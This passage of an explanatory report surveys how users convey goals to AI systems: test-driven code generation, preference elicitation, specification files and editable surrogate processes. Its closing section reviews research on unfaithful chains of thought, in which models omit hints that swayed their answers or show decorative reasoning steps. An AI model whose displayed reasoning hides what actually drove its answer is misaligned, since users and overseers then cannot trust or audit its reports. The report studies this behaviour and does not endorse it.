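*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with three programs. One wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, another wrongly accepts more than two sequences, and the third is correct. The model has also written a mistaken test, which both faulty programs pass and the correct program fails. When the user says that the test is wrong, TiCoder discards both faulty programs. Without the user's answer, it would have ranked a faulty program first, because it initially orders programs by how many of the model's own tests they pass.

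The user can also answer "undefined", in which case TiCoder deletes nothing. This is the right answer to a test about the square root of −4, for instance, if the function is meant only for positive numbers. Even a test with a high score can waste a question this way. For one benchmark task, 8 programs passed a test on an empty list, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score excludes crashes, so this test got 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of all. But the task made no sense for an empty list, so the answer could not narrow the choice.

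TiCoder's larger weakness is that it can find an ambiguity only if the candidate programs disagree about it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements lead models to write programs that behave differently, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that models often settle on the same reading every time. If every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicate, a test on 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 scores 0 and the user is unlikely to see it. For long programs, generating enough versions to compare also takes a lot of computation.

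### What the TiCoder experiments showed

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs, four of them faulty. The second asked the participant to judge two tests as pass or fail, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the test inputs and asked for the outputs. Participants then had to pick the correct program or say there was none.

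| Average result | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The rise to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the questions did not noticeably slow them down.

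These are large effects from a small study under favorable conditions. Most participants were PhD students and the rest were engineers or researchers at Microsoft, although Lahiri's later summary describes all 15 as professional developers. The researchers preselected tests that were sure to eliminate one or two faulty programs, and participants could not edit the request or the code.

Participants also had no goal of their own to convey. The researchers gave them a description of each task and answered their questions about it. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise correct code, which Terry and colleagues call evaluation, but its evidence about specification is more indirect. In one task, participants had to find the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and those without tests had trouble asking what this meant. One managed it only by making up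 a short list of numbers and asking whether the answer would be 1 times 2 times 4. Participants who had test cases used them to ask their questions.

Judging an output was easier than supplying one. Another task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly approved it. When the assistant hid the answer, half the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it.

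A mistake like this does more damage in TiCoder than it would in a conversation. Once the user says the answer is 3, TiCoder deletes every program that returns 0, including the correct one, so only wrong programs remain. The user also has less reason to doubt these programs after helping to choose them. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question. TiCoder could also treat each answer as evidence and rank conflicting programs lower without deleting them. One error would then do less harm, but TiCoder would need to ask more questions.

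In their second experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users by answering the questions from each benchmark task's reference solution, so the answers were never wrong. They report that after five questions, the share of tasks on which the top-ranked program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. But the results they list for individual models average only about 33.5 points, and the two GPT-4 models gained between 16 and 22. Better models had less to gain because they were already right more often. The researchers describe the simulation as an upper bound on what real users would achieve, so its figures should not be added to those from the user study.

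The same experiment shows why it matters that a machine can check a test. On one benchmark, GPT-4 wrote a correct program 67% of the time from the prose description alone, 78% with one test added to the prompt, and 81% with all of the benchmark's tests added. TiCoder reached 82% after a single question. A model may ignore a test in its prompt, but TiCoder runs the test and discards any program that fails. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) also found that tests in the prompt consistently improve a model's code and that showing only some of them helps less. Users with examples should therefore put them in the prompt and also run the finished program on them.

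### Goals that people discover by looking at examples

Programming exercises have correct answers, but many requests depend on taste or judgment, and the user may have no settled answer to convey. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared ways of finding out what such users want. They gave 388 people five minutes each to express their preferences about online articles, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a description, while others answered questions or judged examples that GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

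The interactive methods beat written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the measure also rewarded speed, and people found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three domains, though not significantly so for the loaf of bread. For email addresses, only made-up examples significantly improved GPT-4's predictions over those it made with no information about the person. Written descriptions made its predictions slightly worse, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so the written rule misstated the participant's own preferences.

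*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that people changed their criteria as they worked. It introduces EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets.

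The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. One of the nine said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

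Drift could mean that people are learning what they want, or that they are settling for what the model can do. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule was silly, or they may have grown used to the model's mistakes, and we can't tell which from the study. Standards can also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of answers from fixed model versions. Over 15 months, people's judgements of whether answers were good enough drifted, but their choices of the better answer stayed stable. An interface that learns from examples may therefore get more stable information by asking which of two outputs is closer to the goal than by asking whether one is acceptable.

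Examples can also leave a rule unclear. Participants in the EvalGen study agreed that the output should contain no hashtags. One meant that a tweet with "#Nike" should not produce the entity Nike at all, and another meant only that the # sign should be removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # sign. Grading more outputs could not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check was wrong in the same way, but a sentence of explanation would have solved the problem. TiCoder has the same problem when all its candidates share one interpretation. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) agrees that criteria should come from the outputs, but adds that users need to compare outputs with different scores to see which criteria separate them.

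### Forms that show users what to decide

A form with labelled fields still uses words, but it shows users decisions they might not have known they had to make. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents one for designing app screens with AI. Its fields range from the product's purpose and intended users down to the state of a single button. Users can fill them in directly or write a paragraph that the system sorts into fields. The system also points out conflicts, such as a request for a screen that is both "minimalist" and "information-dense", and suggests larger type if the intended users are elderly.

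Fourteen designers, engineers and product managers used this system and an ordinary chat interface, both running the same model. They rated how well they could express their intent at 5.93 out of 7 with the fields and 4.64 with chat. The gap was wider for how well each one helped them think the design through, at 6.14 against 3.93. These scores are the participants' opinions, and Park and colleagues did not have anyone judge whether the finished screens were better. Some participants said that long descriptions lost nuance when the system divided them into fields, and several had trouble telling "design style" from "visual mood". Park and colleagues suggest keeping the user's original wording visible beside the fields.

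### Specification files for coding agents

Programmers who work with AI agents have gone back to writing specifications. In *specification-driven development*, the agent writes code from a document that describes the intended software. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found such files in more than 73,000 public projects, nearly all of them dating from 2025 or later. In *Spec-driven development with AI*, GitHub promotes its tool Spec Kit by promising that specifications will become "living, executable artifacts". But these files are mostly ordinary prose under standard headings, and Lahiri points out that a machine can't check code against them as it can against a test.

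Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and examined Reddit discussions and 266 active projects. They found that agents draft most of the specifications. Most people who used the tools read only part of the draft or had another agent review it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found the same division of labour in student projects. The prompts used to request a specification from an agent had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec".

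When an agent expands 120 words into several pages, the extra pages contain the agent's guesses. Like any restatement of a request, these pages are useful if the user reads them. One of the practitioners does, and asks of each draft, "is that what I want?" If nobody reads the draft, the guesses end up in the code, and probably in the tests, since agents usually write those too. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or at least approve the conditions for accepting the work, even if an agent writes everything else.

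The files also go out of date. Makers of the tools advise describing what the software should do, not how to build it, but 77.6% of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues analysed included implementation details. Users added these where they didn't trust the agent to work something out. Such details change whenever someone reorganises the code. Even a description of behaviour can become outdated. If a specification limits login sessions to 30 minutes and someone later changes the limit in the code to 60, the next agent to read the file may change it back. An automatic check can find the mismatch but can't determine which number is right.

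Most practitioners said specifications made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. One team that ran a comparison reported on Reddit that the specification method used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove its code was better.

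Benchmark results are somewhat more favorable. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent investigates how the program should behave and writes a specification before another starts coding, which raised pass rates for every model tested. *CodeSpec* (2026) uses executable specifications. On 200 tasks that required adding features to software, its average pass rate was 49.9%, compared with 46.1% for the next-best system using the same model. It fully completed 28 tasks, and the other system completed 26. In *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), agents checked each stage of their plans against the existing code, which raised quality by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

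These gains are consistent with the failure of self-written specifications in *SWE-Proof* if the source of the information determines whether a specification helps. A specification is a good place to record what an agent learns by investigating the software or running a check, but the agent learns nothing new about what the user wants by restating the request more formally.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from making people decide what they want before handing over the work. They propose testing this with three groups of developers. The first would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one but keep it from the agent, and the third would write none. If the second group did as well as the first, any exercise that made developers think ahead would work as well as a specification file.

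### Choosing a form

Prose is enough when the user wants something familiar and would be happy with many versions of it. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word description of a coding agent, and Claude Code built a working agent from it. A language model had written the description. The new agent then built another agent from the same description. Models have presumably seen many such programs, so the description could omit a lot. Prose is also the only one of these forms that easily conveys reasons and priorities, which an agent needs in cases nobody foresaw.

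A test conveys a goal better than prose when two readings of a request give different results and the user can quickly tell which is right. It works poorly when finding the right answer is as hard as the task itself, because one confident mistake in the test can rule out every good solution. For matters of taste, people should see several outputs before committing to a rule, and expect the rule to change. They should also state the rule in words at some point, since the practitioner who wanted no Nike at all could not convey this by grading.

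Logical contracts and domain-specific languages take the most work to check, so they suit narrow components where a rare failure would be serious, such as code that reads untrusted data from the internet. Even there, someone who knows what the component is for should check that the specification rejects a few wrong results, starting with the empty list.

Most requests need prose combined with examples, tests or structured specifications. A paragraph of prose can describe nearly all of a to-do app, but "tasks can repeat weekly" is ambiguous. If the user finishes Monday's task on Wednesday, the next one could be due the following Monday or the following Wednesday. One example with dates settles this, and the user can rerun it as a test whenever the agent changes the code.

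## What is a surrogate process, and what control does it give a user?

Specifications and tests let a user state what a result should be. They don't let the user change how an AI system reaches it, and direct control over a model's working is hard to build. Terry and colleagues suggest a way around this. After the system has produced something, it can work out a simpler way of reaching the same result, or nearly the same, which the user can then change. Terry and colleagues call this simpler version a *surrogate process*. It works in four steps:

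1. The AI system produces an output from the user's request.
2. A second step works backwards from the output to a simpler account of how to produce it.
3. The user reads the account and changes whatever is wrong.
4. The system produces a new output from the edited account.

The user doesn't have to know in advance how to do the work, because they can start by correcting an existing attempt. A surrogate process describes one way to reach the output, which need not be the way the AI reached it. This makes it different from a chain of thought, which a model writes before giving its answer, and from an agent's plan, which a user can edit before any output exists.

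### Surrogate models, which users can only read

The name comes from *surrogate models*, which are simplified versions of complex models. A technique called LIME fits a simple model to a complex one's behavior around a single prediction. If a neural network turns down a loan application, LIME can estimate which of the applicant's details mattered most, but that estimate applies only to that applicant and very similar ones. Other tools train one simple model to imitate the complex model across all its inputs.

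In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate model to explain what uncrewed boats were doing. They recorded ten simulated missions and trained a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests, to predict a boat's behavior from five facts about its state. In simulation, the tree chose correctly among six behaviors about 90% of the time. In a trial with real boats in Boston, it was right 99% of the time, though on only five of the behaviors. One of its explanations was false because a variable that tracked the boat's progress didn't show that a survey had already begun.

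An operator can use this tree to ask why a boat turned, or what it would do if it met an obstacle. But changing the tree would not change the boat's course. With a surrogate process, a user's edits to the simplified account also change what the system does.

### Correcting a spreadsheet calculation

Terry and colleagues' main example is a Microsoft Excel add-in from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). The user types a request such as "Create a new column with the year" for a column of dates. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns the request into a few lines of Python, which the add-in runs to fill in the column. The user never sees the Python, but the add-in translates it into a short list of plain-language steps that the user can edit and resubmit.

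Liu and colleagues describe a journalist with a table of twenty astronauts that lists each one's total hours in space and missions. The journalist types "calculate average mission length", and Codex writes code that counts missions by how often the letters "STS" appear in the list. This works only for Space Shuttle flights. For astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle, the code divides by zero, and their cells in the new column are blank.

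A blank cell is at least easy to notice. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so his average per mission should be 1,653.5 hours. The faulty code finds only one "STS", so it returns 3,307, which looks reasonable.

The journalist sees that the second step divides the hours by `count "STS" from column "Missions"`. Commas separate the missions, so the journalist changes the step to count the commas and add one. Codex writes new code from the edited steps, and the column is now correct. The edit fixes this calculation but doesn't change Codex, which could make the same mistake for the next person.

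The add-in writes the steps with fixed rules instead of a language model, so the same code always produces the same steps. Python uses square brackets both to pick a column from a table and to pick a letter from a word, so the add-in first works out what kind of thing each piece of code refers to. It then fills in a template for each operation. For example, the code `df['Missions'].str.count('STS')` becomes two steps, "select column 'Missions'" and "calculate count 'STS'".

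### Steps that must work as commands

Liu and colleagues distinguish these steps from an explanation of the code. An explanation could be a diagram or a one-sentence summary, and it succeeds if the user understands it. The steps also have to work as a request, so if the user submits them unchanged, the system should do the same thing again.

This approach is called *grounded abstraction matching*. "Abstraction matching" is the problem of phrasing a request at a level of detail the system can handle, and the steps are "grounded" because they come from the user's own request and the code it produced. The steps show the user wording that works, which the user can reuse in the next request. Users learn much less from a stock example such as "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", because they can't tell from it whether the assistant could also look up a colleague's calendar.

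The two purposes sometimes require different words. Programmers call a piece of text a "string", and Codex works well with that word, but many spreadsheet users don't know it. Liu and colleagues used "text" after checking that Codex handled it consistently. Numbered positions were harder because Python counts from zero. When a user asked for "the item in position 1", Codex returned the second item. The add-in adds 1 to such numbers before showing them to the user and subtracts 1 before sending them back to Codex.

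### What the spreadsheet study found

Liu and colleagues tested the add-in with 24 people. Half saw the derived steps, and the other half used a version that gave general advice on writing requests. They were told to break the task into steps themselves, say what form the result should take, and confirm that the request needed no outside knowledge. Everyone did three tasks: counting New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, averaging the astronauts' mission times, and finding houses that met three conditions.

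| Result | Derived steps | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed all tasks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average total time | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests before first solution: Super Bowl | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Requests before first solution: astronauts | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Requests before first solution: houses | 4.50 | 2.42 |

No difference in time, number of requests, reported workload or usability was statistically significant, though the averages were all better with general advice. Participants were thinking aloud as they worked, so the times are a poor guide to how fast either version would be in normal use.

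The two groups responded differently when a result was wrong. People who saw the derived steps went on to the next part of a problem 19 times, compared with 7 times for people given general advice. Liu and colleagues think the steps helped people see that an answer was partly right and worth building on. The group with general advice broke the problem into steps from scratch 13 times, compared with once in the group that already had steps to edit.

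Liu and colleagues report that the overall mix of strategies differed significantly, but they counted each rewritten request separately in their test, even though the same few people wrote many of them. People with derived steps started over more often in the first task (5 times versus 2) and less often in the other two (3 versus 10). Liu and colleagues interpret both of these opposite results as good judgment, since a short request takes little effort to replace and a long one is worth repairing. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

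The participants' comments are the most direct evidence that the steps helped. One person who got the wrong number of Super Bowl wins saw that the code had searched the "Host City" column and asked for the "Winner" column instead. Seven of the 12 reused vocabulary from the steps in later requests. Terry and colleagues cite participants' views that the steps were useful for understanding and debugging the code, but they do not cite the lack of measurable improvement.

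The add-in can only derive steps from code that exists and that its translation rules cover. Of 293 attempts across both groups, 55 produced no code or code that wouldn't run, and the user saw only a generic error message. The rules covered only part of Python and failed on 13 of the 159 requests in the group that relied on them. Codex also sometimes wrote a list of made-up values into the code instead of calculating the answers, which left no method for the steps to describe.

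The study conditions probably made the steps look less useful than they might be elsewhere. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so people in either group could check the results by eye, and 14 of the 24 participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers. Several participants expected the steps to help more with large tables, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

### Does the account reproduce the output?

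The simplest test of a surrogate process is to run it unedited. Liu and colleagues did this with 126 requests based on questions from a programming forum and 191 from their participants. In both sets, the second output matched the first about 85% of the time. Because unedited steps can produce a different output, a user who edits them can't easily tell whether a change came from the edit or from Codex interpreting the steps differently.

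Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, include fidelity checks of this kind in a design pattern they call a "separate explanatory model", in which a complex model does the work and a simpler one answers people's questions. They advise designers to decide in advance which cases the two models must agree on and how much disagreement is acceptable, to test unusual cases, and to tell users where the simpler model is unreliable. They also advise repeating the checks whenever the complex model changes, because the simpler one may no longer match it. They prefer a single model when one can be both good enough and easy to understand.

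They also warn that a simple model can match the outputs without describing the mechanism behind them. This matters less for a surrogate process than for a scientific explanation. How Codex arrived at its code doesn't matter to the journalist, who needs steps that calculate mission times correctly, though it would matter to someone trying to predict Codex's next mistake.

Zhu and colleagues examined the pattern only by reasoning about hypothetical cases, and their users question the simple model but don't edit it. Once users can edit the account, it must match the original output and also lead to the right new output after an edit.

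### Does an edit do what the user expects?

An edit is most predictable when a fixed procedure applies it to the system. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for neural networks that predict whether a person has a high income, a house will sell for a high price, or a patient has heart disease. Its tool, CoExplain, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Users can rewrite the tree, and CoExplain turns the rewritten tree into a new network.

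Each test in the tree, such as "age is at least 40", becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no. Let *p* and *q* be the answers to two tests, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network then combines them with simple arithmetic:

- Both are true: max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)
- At least one is true: min(1, *p* + *q*)

The first formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both answers are yes, and 0 if only one is. So the network follows the user's rule exactly as long as every answer is a clear yes or no. To let the network learn from data afterwards, Chen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve, which blurs cases near a threshold. For example, two answers of 0.7 combine to 0.4.

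Users can also ask CoExplain to improve their tree. It can either adjust just the thresholds or rearrange the whole tree, and two sliders let users limit how much the new tree differs from theirs.

Across the three prediction tasks, the tree's predictions matched the network's in 96.5% to 97.5% of cases. That is much better than the 85% for Liu and colleagues' steps, but these networks were much easier to imitate because each used only four or five facts about a person or house.

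Chen and colleagues then compared three groups, 43 people in all. One group could only read the tree, one could edit it alone, and one could edit it with CoExplain's help. Participants tried to predict the AI's output for new cases. For house prices, those who could only read the tree were right 61.9% of the time with the tree in front of them, compared with 89.6% for those who edited it alone and 87.6% for those who had help.

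Part of the reason is that participants were predicting a system that now followed their own rules. "I know the rule well because I created it," one participant said. The result shows that the edits took effect and that people could tell what the edited AI would do, but not that they had come to understand the original network.

Control also let people make the AI worse. On data like the network's training data, average accuracy was 78.9% when people could only read the tree, 59.8% when they edited it alone, and 69.9% when they had help. Chen and colleagues had deliberately created a conflict with that data by giving participants guidelines drawn from a different set of cases. On cases that fitted the guidelines, average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 71.4% with editing alone and 75.7% with help, although the overall difference among the groups was not significant. Whether an edit improves a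 system therefore depends on whether the user knows something about future cases that the system hasn't learned.

### When a language model writes the account

Fixed rules work for spreadsheet calculations and decision trees because, unlike most software, both contain a limited set of operations. *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025) describes PASTA, a tool in which a language model summarizes any piece of code in one to three sentences. The programmer edits the summary, and a model changes the code to match it.

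*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea further. Suppose a function returns the names and email addresses of active users, and a programmer wants it to group them by email domain. The programmer types that as a short instruction, and NaturalEdit proposes a change to the summary and marks the new words. The programmer can correct the change before NaturalEdit edits the code. The model then receives the original code along with the old and new summaries, which directs it to the part that should change. In the spreadsheet add-in, by contrast, Codex rewrites the whole calculation from the steps, so editing one step can also change how Codex handles another.

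Editing code through a summary was slightly less successful than giving the same model the instruction directly. On two sets of Python editing tasks, NaturalEdit's success rate was 1.92% lower on average and 8.98% lower in the worst case. Most of the errors came from summaries that omitted an important detail, such as how to handle a boundary value. The success rate fell by 4.45% for detailed instructions but rose by 0.48% for brief, vague ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing a vague request into the summary helps clarify it, whereas a detailed instruction already includes what the summary might lose.

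They also ran a study in which 20 programmers used both NaturalEdit and a basic version that made them edit a fixed summary by hand, much as in PASTA or the spreadsheet add-in. With the basic version, the programmers avoided the summary almost entirely and made 95 of 111 changes by typing a direct instruction. One called editing the summary "cumbersome". With NaturalEdit, they made 72 of 104 changes through the summary, and 95.0% of the work was correct, compared with 81.7% with the basic version. The two versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study which differences helped.

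The programmers rarely rewrote the summaries, even with NaturalEdit. In 58 of the 79 cases where they approved a changed summary, they accepted the model's wording without editing it. The summaries are still useful if programmers read them. Some noticed, for instance, that NaturalEdit had interpreted an instruction about dates as a fixed list of month names instead of a general format. But Tang and colleagues couldn't tell from their logs how often the summaries misrepresented an instruction, or how often the programmers noticed. They warn that an easily readable summary can make people feel more in control while hiding a mistake.

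### Is the account simpler than the original?

A surrogate process is useful only if it is easier to understand than the process it replaces. Liu and colleagues' steps follow the code almost operation by operation, so they are easier to read but hardly shorter. That works for a two-line spreadsheet calculation, but for a program of several hundred lines, the user would get about as many lines of awkward English.

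A model can write a much shorter account by leaving out details, but users then can't edit those details. If the system rebuilds the output from the account alone, the model must guess them again, as it does with any underspecified request. Simpler accounts therefore tend to be less faithful. NaturalEdit lets users choose between an overview and a nearly line-by-line description of the code. They often switched to the detailed version before making a change, partly because small edits there seemed less likely to affect other parts of the code.

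A summary may also describe what the code seems meant to do rather than what it does. Two researchers who checked NaturalEdit's summaries for six programming tasks rated nearly all of them highly, so clear errors may be uncommon. Still, in the astronaut example, a model could easily summarize the faulty code as "divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of missions". That summary matches the journalist's request and reads better than `count "STS" from column "Missions"`, but it would have hidden the mistake. Where a wrong detail could spoil the result, it is safer to let a model write the overview and use fixed rules to state the calculation underneath.

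## Does the reasoning an AI shows its users reflect how it reached the answer?

Many AI products display text labelled "thinking" with their answers. Users can easily take this text for a record of how the AI reached the answer. A true record would give them much of the transparency that Terry and colleagues want from process alignment, which includes observing and auditing how a system works. Users would also learn more from it than from a surrogate process, which only has to describe one way of reaching the output.

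The reasoning an AI shows its users is at best a partial record of how it reached the answer. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can leave out things that influenced the answer. The leading AI companies show users only a summary of this chain. People can misunderstand even a complete record.

### What current products show

No setting gives developers Claude's raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers. They can get either a summary written by a different model or no text. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return no text by default, so a product built on them can show its users a summary only if the developer has requested one.

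In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude has to find the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The summary names a standard method, Euclid's algorithm, and lists three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147, 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21, and 147 is 7 × 21. The answer is therefore 21. The summary is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't show users whether Claude's own reasoning was as tidy or included false starts.

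Google and OpenAI have similar policies. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, developers can get only summaries of the reasoning, and only if they request them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies' documentation allows outsiders to inspect, reports that OpenAI counts the tokens a model uses for reasoning but shows only a summary of the reasoning. Developers have to turn on OpenAI's summaries, according to documentation that a user quotes in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on the company's forum.

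Users can read these summaries but can't change the reasoning by editing them. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted copy of the full chain, and they must return it unaltered when the conversation continues. If a developer chooses to receive no summary, Anthropic's servers ignore any text the developer puts in its place. The journalist with the astronaut table could change the step that counted "STS" and have Codex write new code from it, but could only object to a reasoning summary in a new message.

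Developers have some control over how much a model reasons. OpenAI has settings that run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and Anthropic and Google have similar ones. Higher settings make the model more thorough but slower and more expensive to use. No setting lets a user correct a particular step in the reasoning.

### Does the chain match what the model did?

Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer. A language model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far feeds into the next token. But the model also does a lot of calculation to produce each token, and none of that appears in the text. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. It can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the answer, or because it includes steps that didn't.

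A common test for omissions is to introduce an influence deliberately and see whether the chain mentions it. The version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) works like this:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint in front of the question, for instance that an expert chose C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
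4. Another language model reads the chain from each of these cases and judges whether it mentions the hint.

As a hypothetical example, if the hint changed 200 answers and 80 of their chains of thought mentioned it, the model would score 40%. The researchers use a language model as the judge because a keyword search could count chains that repeat the hint without using it in the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier results from this kind of test. In one comparison, three reasoning models, which write long chains before they answer, were substantially more faithful than similar models that don't. The comparison used one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other researchers found that chains from more natural settings, without planted hints, are frequently unfaithful too. Faithfulness also varies with the task and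 the structure of the chain, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is.

Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it isn't necessarily unfaithful. For example, a hint might make the model consider option C more closely and then find good reasons for choosing it. The chain gives the reasons that led to the answer but doesn't explain why the model looked closely at C, so it is incomplete rather than false. The paper tested this on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its measurements may not carry over to the much larger models in current products.

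The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning matters for research on how models work, but less for a user deciding whether to trust an answer. If the user mentions a guess and the AI agrees, the user needs to know whether the guess influenced the answer. Reasoning that leaves out that influence doesn't help them any more than false reasoning does.

Researchers edit a model's chain of thought to find steps that didn't influence its answer. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chains short, reworded them or inserted mistakes. If the model still gives the same answer, it probably wasn't relying on the part they changed.

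*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies this method to single steps. The researchers make small random changes to the numbers in a step, so that "12 × 15 = 180" might become "12 × 15 = 183", and look at what the model then answers. The effect of a step is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(original answer, step intact) − P(original answer, step altered)

If the model gives its original answer 90% of the time with the step intact and 30% of the time with it altered, the effect is 0.6 and the step matters a lot. If both figures are 90%, the effect is zero and the step is, in the paper's terms, decorative.

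The researchers also compare the two versions of a step after altering the numbers in all the steps before it. Without this second comparison, they could miss steps that matter. Given the altered "183", a model may redo the multiplication from the earlier steps and still reach the right answer, so the step looks useless even if the model would normally have followed it.

The "aha moments" in the title are places where a model seems to notice a mistake or have an insight. A user who reads "wait, let me check that" may trust the answer more, even if the step is decorative and did not affect the answer.

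### Does the summary match the chain?

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary to see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". Neither company supports these statements with a measurement. Google's advice also assumes that the chain of thought is faithful, since even a perfect summary can't include an influence that the chain of thought omits.

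Omissions in the chain of thought and in its summary compound. If 60% of chains mentioned a hint that changed the answer, and half of the summaries of those chains kept the mention, users would learn about the hint in only 30% of cases. A summary could easily omit the hint, because the mention may be one sentence among hundreds and have nothing to do with solving the problem.

Missing details also caused most of the errors with Tang and colleagues' code summaries, but their programmers could compare a summary with the code. Users of a commercial model can't check a summary this way because they don't have the raw chain of thought. Claude doesn't receive the summary, so it can't correct mistakes in it.

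The companies could run the hint experiment on both the raw chains and the summaries and count how many mentions of the hint the summaries leave out. Outside researchers can run it only on the summaries, so if the hint is missing they can't tell whether it was absent from the raw chain or dropped in the summary. Anthropic says it summarises the chain to prevent misuse. Several of its newer models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, so researchers can't rely on asking for it there.

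### Do readers understand what they read?

Even a complete chain may not help if people misread it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain influenced later ones. It used raw chains that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving 15 school arithmetic problems, all of which both models solved.

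To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. They switched off the random variation in the model's output, so only the removal could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as influence and 8 or higher as no influence, and set aside the cases in between.

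They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. In each question, participants had to identify the only one of four marked sentences that had influenced a later sentence. They could also see how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had a background in science or technology, used AI often, or took longer over a question did no better than others. The most popular answer was right on about 40% of questions, and it was no more reliable when at least half the participants agreed.

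One problem shows why the test was so hard. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how many meters he runs in total. Partway through its chain, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Removing a more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 meters, made little difference because the model could still read that number in the problem itself.

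Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning text at face value, and that models use language under very different rules from ours. Their results support this for how a chain of reasoning develops from one sentence to the next. They provide less evidence about which facts an answer depends on, because the researchers didn't measure how each removal affected the final answer. The model would probably still have multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 without the sentence about breaking the problem down.

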